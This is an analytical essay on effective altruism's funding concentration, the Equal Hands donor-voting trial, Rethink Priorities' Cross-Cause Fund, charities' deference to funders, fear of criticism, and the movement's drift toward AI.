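Mid-sized donors are a more practical source of money than small ones. To raise $1 million, a charity needs either 40,000 people giving $25, which is more than most charities could hope to find, or 50 people giving $20,000. Rowe thought it possible to find 5,000 more people who would give $20,000 a year, or $100 million a year in total. That looks optimistic, since someone who gives away a tenth of their income has to earn $200,000 to give that much.

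Costs have also risen. Marcus Abramovitch pointed out in the comments that the $75,000 or so that once let Rowe hire staff would no longer cover one salary at most EA organizations. He suggested that they become more frugal, with typical pay of $50,000 to $60,000. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor who had moved into direct work, replied that most people who could earn $500,000 elsewhere will refuse to work for $50,000, and that some who accept will burn out.

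### Equal Hands

Even when there are more donors, the rich still have more say. *Announcing Equal Hands* (Rowe, 2024) introduced a six-month trial of one of Rowe's suggestions from 2022, which he ran as a volunteer with no budget. Each month, participants pledged at least $25 and voted on how to divide everyone's money among animal welfare, global health, global catastrophic risks, EA community building and climate change. Every vote counted the same, whatever the size of the pledge.

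Rowe averaged the votes, applied the average to the total pledged, and told each donor how much to give to which cause. Donors chose charities from a list, paid them directly instead of through a shared fund, and sent in receipts. A backer covered up to $500 a month in broken pledges, and anyone who broke a second pledge was removed from the group.

The announcement gives an example with three donors:

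| | Pledge | Animal welfare | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A's vote | $500 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Donor B's vote | $50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Donor C's vote | $100 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Average vote | | 16.67% | 33.33% | 50% |
| Money under Equal Hands | $650 | $108.33 | $216.67 | $325 |
| Money if each gave alone | $650 | $250 | $100 | $300 |

B and C still give to the causes they voted for. The whole change comes out of A's money, and animal welfare gets $141.67 less than A would have given it.

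Small donors therefore have a strong reason to join. On 7 December 2024, 12 people had pledged $2,915 for that month. A thirteenth person giving $25 would bring the pool to $2,940 and control one vote in 13, or about $226, the figure Rowe advertised. That figure overstates the effect for a popular cause. If the other 12 were already sending 40 percent of the pool to the newcomer's favorite, that cause would go from $1,166 to about $1,312, a gain of $146, which is still far more than $25. But somebody who joined with $1,000 would control only about $301. When a commenter suggested recruiting a big donor, Rowe agreed that such donors had the least incentive to take part and would add the most value.

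In the first month, October 2024, 20 donors pledged $4,430, and all but two kept their pledges. On their own, they would have put 61 percent of the money into animal welfare and 8 percent into catastrophic risks. The average vote gave animal welfare 39 percent and catastrophic risks 27 percent, so the scheme moved roughly $900 from animal welfare to catastrophic risks. The donors who cared most about animals tended to give the largest sums, while those who cared about catastrophic risks were more numerous and often pledged the minimum. After two months, 22 people had given $7,495, and Rowe was spending about 45 minutes a month on administration. His list of Forum posts, which runs to November 2025, has no final report on the trial.

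The early results show that the scheme is cheap to run and that most people pay what they owe, but not that the group chose better than its members would have alone, which was the reason for trying it. The 22 volunteers also didn't represent the movement. A cause could gain by getting more of its supporters to join at $25 each, and something like that happened in October, possibly without anyone intending it.

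The strongest criticism came from a commenter called Larks, who thought Equal Hands wastes expert knowledge by giving everyone an equal vote. Rowe had imagined a rich donor who gives to animal charities and a poorer one who works at them and doubts that they do much good. Larks said the poorer donor could write an article, or the rich one could hire the poorer one as a consultant or hand over the decision. Any of these would give an expert real influence over a large sum.

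Another commenter, Jason, replied that this works only if the rich donor recognizes the right expert. He also argued that wealthy donors may have reasons unrelated to effectiveness, such as fear of bad publicity. His example was Good Ventures, a foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money and had recently stopped funding several areas without judging them ineffective. The richest donors already decide where most of the money goes, so he thought an equal vote could make sense for the small remainder. Larks had also argued that people who get rich tend to have accurate views about the world. Rowe went through about 15 donors he had dealt with, each of whom had given more than $1 million, and guessed that a third had inherited their wealth and that luck had played a large part for another fifth.

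Larks is right about Rowe's example. The doubter knows something specific about animal charities, but their vote would show only that they want a slightly lower percentage to go to animals. Voting is easier to defend where donors disagree about values, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters, because nobody is an expert on those questions.

### A model in place of a vote

Rethink Priorities has since tried to divide money among causes by calculation. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* describes how donors pool their money and a model splits it among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The first round, in 2026, gave out more than $700,000, over 90 times what Equal Hands moved in its first two months.

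The model starts with several worldviews, each a set of moral commitments and beliefs about the world, weighted by how likely it is to be right. It measures every result, from a life saved to a shrimp's reduced suffering, in equivalent years of human life, and scores each fund under each worldview. If a worldview includes the belief that an AI catastrophe will happen soon, funds that don't work on AI risk score lower under it, because a catastrophe could undo what they achieve. The model also lowers a fund's score as the fund receives more money. It combines the scores in several ways because there is no agreement on the right one.

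The calculation deals with Larks's complaint better than voting does. An expert with new evidence about hens can get an estimate changed, and the change will affect the whole pool. But a few people at Rethink Priorities choose the worldviews and their weights, so the calculation brings back the concentrated judgment that Rowe wanted to reduce. Donors who disagree can enter their own assumptions in an online tool and get a personal split, though this doesn't change how the pool is split. The two methods could work together if donors voted on the weights and researchers supplied the facts.

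Rethink Priorities has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Webster discloses these grants and says the cost-effectiveness analyses are independent.

### What funders don't hear

Equal Hands and the Cross-Cause Fund decide how much each cause gets, but grantmakers still pick the charities for the Cross-Cause Fund. In *On deference to funders*, Rowe (2025) argued that EA charities give grantmakers' opinions too much weight. He had seen one organization change its strategy after about three sentences of feedback, without a conversation. Leaders of two others told him they didn't fully understand a funder's argument but had moved heavily towards it anyway.

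Grantmakers see many projects and can compare them, but their information is skewed because a charity that admits a failure may lose its income, and one that criticizes another looks as if it is competing for the money. Rowe estimated that only about 1.5 of the six managers of the EA Animal Welfare Fund had any experience of direct animal work, and thought the fund would waste fewer grants if more of them did. This conflicts somewhat with his 2022 request, because the obvious way to get experienced grantmakers is to hire people away from charities. Rowe acknowledged that it wouldn't be ideal for the best charity staff to leave their work either.

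Rowe called the essay an unfinished draft with extremely low confidence, and he left out names to protect people, so nobody can check his examples. The comments give them some support. Eleanor McAree, a grantmaker in animal welfare, said grantees so rarely admit that a program isn't working that it was refreshing to hear one do so. Nick Laing, whose charity gets most of its money from outside EA, found the stories bizarre and said no funder had ever suggested a major change of course to him. Ozzie Gooen thought charities might be responding more to Open Philanthropy's power than to respect for its views. If so, telling charities to think for themselves won't help much until they have other sources of funding.

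In *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual*, Rowe (2025) looked for that money outside the movement. If an adviser persuades an EA donor to move $1 million from a project producing 95 units of good per dollar to one producing 105, the gain is 10 million units. Persuading an ordinary foundation to move $1 million from a project that does no good to one producing 10 units per dollar gains just as much, even though that project is far less cost-effective than either of the EA donor's options.

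The two are equal only if the adviser is equally likely to succeed. Caroline Mills, a fundraiser for ten years, replied that ordinary donors give for personal reasons that are hard to influence, and that winning them over can take years. If the adviser succeeds with the foundation a tenth as often, the expected gain falls to 1 million units. Rowe himself also objected that if the best projects are many times better than the good ones, moving money from the good ones to the best can be worth more than any improvement at an ordinary foundation.

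### How concentrated the money is in 2026

Funding in EA is still heavily concentrated. Rowe wrote in November 2025 that charities he had worked at often got 80 percent or more of their money from a single funder. Coefficient Giving approved over $400 million in 2025 to help people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). That is about 570 times the Cross-Cause Fund's first round and four times what Rowe's 5,000 extra donors would give.

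GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists more than 35,000 donors, so a charity that GiveWell supports can survive the loss of almost any one of them. But most of those donors rely on GiveWell's research, so the charity could still lose a great deal if GiveWell changed its mind about it. In FTX's regranting, by contrast, many people chose where the money went, but it came from one source.

EA charities may get new money from staff at Anthropic, the AI company, some of whom might donate large amounts of their shares. The Forum post *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* warns that every charity may pitch these donors directly, and that some charities may be tempted to mislead them. The gifts would give more people control over large sums, but until the staff sell their shares, the money will depend on how well Anthropic does.

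## Speaking up, fitting in and reaching outsiders

When one funder supplies most of a charity's budget, its staff have a reason to be careful about what they say in public. Rowe thought the fear of speaking up was fairly justified, because criticizing EA's leaders probably did hurt careers. He also thought the community preferred to pretend otherwise when it invited criticism.

His own list was an example, because he had cut a handful of items that he expected readers to take badly enough to harm him or his employer. He considered everything he cut important and fair. He thought cutting the items was the right decision, but that it was bad he felt the need to. He had also heard of EA leaders asking people to take down criticism that seemed reasonable, for example because it made a big deal of something minor.

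After he posted, far more people contacted him privately to agree with this item than with any other. That suggests the fear is common, although people who share it are also the most likely to write privately instead of commenting. Four months before the post, Gaensbauer (2022) had described a slightly different problem in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*. Gaensbauer found suggesting improvements to an organization too much hassle, rather than frightening, because someone would treat any suggestion as sabotage.

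The fear can be reasonable even if funders almost never punish anyone. Suppose a charity gets $1.6 million of its $2 million budget from one funder. If criticizing that funder raises the chance of losing the money by 2 percentage points, the expected cost is $32,000 a year. The charity bears all of it, while any benefit from a better funder goes to everyone in EA. A charity that loses its funding will also struggle to tell whether the criticism was the reason, because EA's funders rarely criticize projects in public and mostly just decline to fund them.

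### The limits of anonymity

Nuño Sempere offered a partial fix in the comments. People could send him criticism anonymously, and he would reword it with the language model GPT-3 and publish it after a random delay. The contest also had an anonymous form, but Google's interface made it look as if the form recorded names. Vaintrob removed the file-upload option, which had caused the confusion.

Rowe was glad the form existed but thought it could solve only part of the problem. In his view, many of the most important criticisms concern organizations that act against their stated values. Often only a few people know what happened, so the details identify the source however carefully someone rewords them. He had noticed many people in EA voicing general worries without pointing to specific cases. He wrote that the worries might be unjustified, or that the people voicing them might be unwilling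 to discuss the specifics. Outsiders can't tell which, so this item on his list is hard to test.

### The contest as a test

The contest did pay for criticism of powerful organizations. Sempere won $5,000 for estimating that the $200 million Open Philanthropy spent on criminal justice reform had done less good than its global health grants. Two more $5,000 prizes went to the critique of Animal Charity Evaluators and to a review that faulted CEA for understaffing, too few project evaluations and poor public communication.

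The second and third pieces appeared under pseudonyms, as did an honorable mention on hiring senior operations staff. Sempere also won $1,000 for a critique that he sent only to the organization concerned. The judges agreed that keeping it private would probably work better, but encouraged him to either report within a year how the organization had responded or publish the critique. The prizes show that the community didn't punish all criticism, but some people who had written careful, constructive reviews of EA organizations still preferred not to sign them, roughly as Rowe would have predicted.

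Zvi Mowshowitz was glad the contest existed and thought the prize money was good, but he argued that its framing favored criticism from within EA's own assumptions. He listed 21 of these, including utilitarianism, an emphasis on what people can measure, and distributing money through grant applications, and said he strongly disagreed with 13. He didn't think the organizers had steered entrants on purpose.

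Mowshowitz based this on a close reading of the judging criteria. He saw no need for the organizers' list of seven virtues, since a judge can ask whether an entry changed anyone's mind. He particularly disliked the request for constructive entries, because errors often survive when people feel they can't report a problem without offering a solution. The organizers had said it was fine just to point out a problem, but he thought entrants would take that as second best. His reading may be too suspicious, since Vaintrob and colleagues had invited everything from fact-checking to philosophical critiques.

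Many of the judges disagreed with Mowshowitz's claims, including his list of assumptions, but they liked the list as a starting point for discussion. They also complained that the piece made few concrete recommendations. He had objected to the standard that critiques should make such recommendations, so their complaint supports him a little.

Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000, named a related habit "EA judo": answering an outside criticism by saying that it makes EA stronger. If a critic says that EA neglects political change, for example, the reply is that EA should fund political change if that does the most good, so the critic has helped EA. The reply is sometimes correct, but it lets people accept a criticism in principle without changing what they do, which was also Wildeford's complaint. Several judges started using the phrase after reading Nielsen.

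### Shallow and deep critiques

About ten anonymous members of EA, most of whom worked on existential risk, extended the argument in *Doing EA Better* (2023), a post of more than 20,000 words. They began discussing it in the summer of the contest and had written most of it before FTX collapsed. They stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers, their access to EA events and their chances of funding.

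They argued that EA welcomes "shallow" critiques but resists "deep" ones. A shallow critique proposes a technical adjustment in EA's own vocabulary, such as rating a program 12 percent higher. A deep critique may say that one of EA's basic methods is wrong, criticize a prominent person, sound like an outsider wrote it, or start from different politics. Their main example was the losing contest entry on conflicts of interest over Sam Bankman-Fried's money. Its author had also used a pseudonym for fear of repercussions. One judge later recommended the entry, without agreeing with everything in it.

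A critic who later went through the judges' summaries counted only four of the 31 winners as criticism of effective altruism itself, the kind that might make a member think less of the movement. The four were Nielsen's essay, Tyler Alterman's account of his disillusionment, an essay about disillusionment in general and Rowe's list. Together they received $12,000, a tenth of the prize money. The count leaves out the critiques of Open Philanthropy and CEA, which probably took more nerve to write than a philosophical essay. It also doesn't cover the losing entries, and if few of the 341 entries attacked EA's foundations, the judges may have treated those few fairly. One judge suspected that entries which questioned basic assumptions tended to offer less practical advice, because doing both takes a lot of work.

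The winners also suggest that "deep" covers too many kinds of criticism. The judges rewarded attacks on basic assumptions and on the ideas of well-known people, but not radical politics or doubts about where a major donor's money came from. The claim is more convincing if it covers only the two kinds they didn't reward.

*Doing EA Better* gives another example, a paper by the researchers Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticized some of EA's approaches to existential risk. Cremer and Kemp said they lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" because of it. According to *Doing EA Better*, several senior figures tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. In this account, the pressure came from colleagues guessing how funders would react, not from the funders. So a funder's promise to tolerate criticism may not help much if people further down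 don't believe it.

*Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a Forum post from the same month, takes the opposite view. It argues that a funder's best reason to reject a critic would be that the criticism revealed seriously bad thinking, and that good-faith critics who fear this mostly have imposter syndrome. That may be right about funders, but it doesn't address nervous colleagues. At one event for people from EA organizations, attendees rated how far their organization deferred to Open Philanthropy in setting priorities. The average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The figure for CEA was 2.1.

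*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from the long post, proposes that funders pay known critics for a year of writing, that contest panels include people with unorthodox views, and that a new foundation with its own money investigate EA. Nielsen had similarly suggested that the contest add a second panel of judges strongly opposed to EA. Comparing the two panels' choices would have been an easy way to test Mowshowitz's argument.

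### Trust after FTX

Surveys offer some evidence about trust in leaders but little about fear. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* covers 398 people who answered around the end of 2023. Most of them trusted CEA, Open Philanthropy and the careers organization 80,000 Hours, though CEA was clearly the least trusted of the three. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly since the weeks after FTX's collapse. Forty-one percent agreed that EA had a leadership vacuum, and 22 percent disagreed. Among the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community, 20 percent called its leadership a very important reason.

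The true figures are probably worse, because people who had left EA in disgust were less likely to answer. Rethink Priorities didn't ask whether people felt free to criticize, and low trust doesn't show that they were afraid to.

Some of the caution is about EA's reputation. In the same survey, 31 percent said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. Will MacAskill (2025), one of EA's founders, criticized this caution in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). He complained that after FTX the core of the movement adopted a "PR mentality", asking what would be good for EA's brand instead of what was true and important. He thought the main effect was that EA's public discussion withered.

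### Being in EA without being a longtermist

RuHats, a commenter under Rowe's list, had kept quiet for another reason. RuHats found EA around 2011, when it was mostly about global poverty, and chose a career on 80,000 Hours' advice. About ten years later, RuHats returned and took an EA job, but often felt disconnected and heard the same from friends and colleagues. For example, an 80,000 Hours article on climate change dealt almost entirely with whether it was an existential risk. RuHats almost posted a comment, but expected to "get shot down" for not having read enough about longtermism. The reply to Rowe was RuHats's first comment on the Forum.

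This was the kind of experience Rowe had in mind. When people said EA was becoming more longtermist, others would answer that grants for global health were growing too. Rowe thought this answer missed the social side. The movement's leading thinkers and recruiters focused on longtermism, most of the excitement was about it, and people who joined for other causes tended to drift towards it.

Michael Wiebe objected that MacAskill, a leading longtermist, supported work to reduce lead poisoning and had said that even the most hardcore longtermists valued such work. Wiebe also asked what Rowe meant by "longtermist". Rowe said he mostly meant a focus on existential risk, and agreed that most longtermists he met were excited about other causes. But he thought social pressure still pushed people toward longtermism. He added that this wasn't necessarily bad, because longtermist problems were so neglected.

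Wiebe's evidence doesn't really contradict Rowe's, because a longtermist can value work on lead poisoning and still write articles that make someone like RuHats feel out of place.

### The move to AI

Since then the pull has come more from AI than from longtermism in general. 80,000 Hours now focuses on helping AI go well. MacAskill wrote that EA can feel as if it is "getting eaten" by the field of AI safety, whose groups often displace EA groups on university campuses. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, the summary of a 2026 interview, divides the conversation into five subjects, three of which are AI's character, making deals with AI systems that may not share human goals, and society after superintelligence. Even the part on EA is about where its members should focus in the age of AGI.

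Rowe has said that good posts on the Forum are becoming much rarer, largely because many of its former heavy users now mostly work on AI and the site isn't great for discussing it. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (2025), a member of the team that runs the site guessed, with low confidence, that it had too few core contributors to sustain a strong community. MacAskill called the Forum "pretty underwhelming" and recommended LessWrong, a site with a longer history of discussing AI, to anyone who wanted good intellectual engagement.

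In *Yarrow's Quick takes*, Yarrow, who doubts that AGI is near, wrote about having enjoyed a local EA community in the years after 2015. Yarrow now disagreed with most of what the movement was about, because AGI had come to dominate it. In Rethink Priorities' survey, about 49 people, or 16 percent of those who explained their dissatisfaction, said too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason for it.

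EA's funding has shifted less than its attention. Coefficient Giving's $400 million for people and farm animals in 2025 would have been a good answer to anyone who said EA had abandoned those causes. Similarly, a commenter pointed out to MacAskill that GiveWell had raised a record $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy. MacAskill welcomed the successes but replied that EA should be doing the most good, not just a lot of good.

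So Rowe was right about the direction, but it may have affected people outside the dominant cause differently than he expected. He described a community that pulled its members towards longtermism. MacAskill describes AI specialists who have moved on from EA and regard it as a "legacy movement", while some who remain want to return to global health and animals. Someone like RuHats may now face less pressure, but also has fewer people to talk to.

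MacAskill proposes a third course, in which EA keeps its older causes and takes on neglected problems in the transition to advanced AI, such as AI-enabled coups and the welfare of AI systems. About half of EA's online debate would concern that transition. His list of causes also includes s-risks, which Rowe thought EA had sidelined. His proposal would probably make the movement livelier, but it wouldn't win back Yarrow.

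### Reaching people outside EA

Rowe's request about outsiders rests on an argument about diminishing returns. If EA's grants keep improving, they get closer to the best use of the money, and there is less to gain from changing minds within EA. Yet the movement put much more effort into shaping the priorities of a few EA thinkers than into persuading funders elsewhere.

This assumes that EA isn't missing any huge opportunities, and Rowe's other requests give reason to doubt that. If animal advocates neglected the most important animals for a decade, a good argument addressed to EA's own animal funders could still do a great deal of good. MacAskill thinks EA can lose nine tenths of the good it might do by getting its focus slightly wrong. But the case for persuading outsiders doesn't need the assumption, because outsiders can have so much room to improve that even a small change is worthwhile,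 as Rowe's later example of the ordinary foundation showed.

Julian Hazell gave a different reason in the comments. He doubted that a fairly small group of people unusually open to counterintuitive ideas could by itself solve the problems EA works on, especially highly technical ones like AI safety. He thought EA would need a large coalition, including many people who would never attend its conferences. AI safety has since gained its own institutions and training programs, so part of that coalition now exists, but the field also competes with EA for members. MacAskill reports that people with an EA background tend to be far more useful in AI safety than those without one, though he couldn't share many of his examples.

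*A critique of the EA community's approach to influencing non-EA actors*, posted in January 2024, takes up the subject directly and links to Rowe's list in a footnote. Its author wrote the one-page critique in about an hour for an application to a program that trains people to start charities. The author was reasonably confident that EA neglected outside funders, charities and individuals, but unsure how much this mattered in the short term. The post asked for collaborators to develop the argument.

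The best evidence came from a commenter who was interviewing grantmakers at private foundations. None said EA had influenced their grants. About a quarter were openly hostile to the idea, and the rest were neutral. Yet all of their foundations had adopted at least some of "trust-based philanthropy", a recent approach that gives charities more freedom in how they spend a grant. The commenter had once proposed an organization to redirect foundation money towards more effective causes, but concluded from the feedback that foundations were too hard to influence.

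The comparison shows that foundations do change, but trust-based philanthropy requires much less of them. A foundation can adopt it and keep supporting the same charities, whereas adopting EA usually means supporting different ones. Many US foundations can't easily do that, for example because the founder's instructions restrict the money to a particular place. The commenter suggested a version of EA that helps a foundation do as much good as it can within such limits. This seems the most likely way to get foundations to listen, though some people in EA would say it waters down EA's principles.

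### Work that everyone enjoys

Rowe's last request on community life was for people in EA to be more suspicious of how interesting they all find the work. He had enjoyed all of his own EA jobs, but saw no reason why the most important problems should also be the ones he found interesting. He therefore suspected that his interests had biased his choices and that the same was happening across the movement.

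Two commenters denied that everyone enjoys EA work. Aaron Gertler found it only "mildly interesting" on average, and preferred to read about psychology, business and games. He thought Rowe might be describing people who spend their free time on the Forum and EA Twitter. Shay Ben Moshe, who had worked in pure mathematics and cybersecurity, said that many people with strong technical backgrounds in Israel's EA community found most EA jobs rather dull, because research mostly meant reviewing other people's studies and the software was too simple. He thought technical AI safety might be very interesting, but he wasn't convinced it was as important or as solvable as EA claimed, and he worried that Rowe might be right about motivated reasoning in that field.

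Rowe guessed that at least 90 percent of the people he dealt with in EA were excited by its ideas, but acknowledged that working at an EA organization affected whom he met. Ben Moshe acknowledged the opposite bias, because he mostly met engineers who had found no EA job they liked. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 100 people consider EA jobs and half of them find the work interesting. If 80 percent of the interested half take a job and only 20 percent of the others do, the staff will consist of 40 people who find the work interesting and 10 who don't, whether or not the work is important.

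Enjoyment among staff is therefore weak evidence of bias. It would be more worrying if EA chose its causes because they were interesting. MacAskill calls it "a very fortunate bonus" that the new areas he recommends are so intellectually fertile, which is the kind of coincidence Rowe wanted people to distrust. MacAskill has separate arguments for these areas, mainly that they matter a great deal and few people work on them. He also points out that public campaigning pays much less than technical AI safety and attracts more hatred. If Rowe's suspicion is right, EA probably underrates jobs like campaigning.
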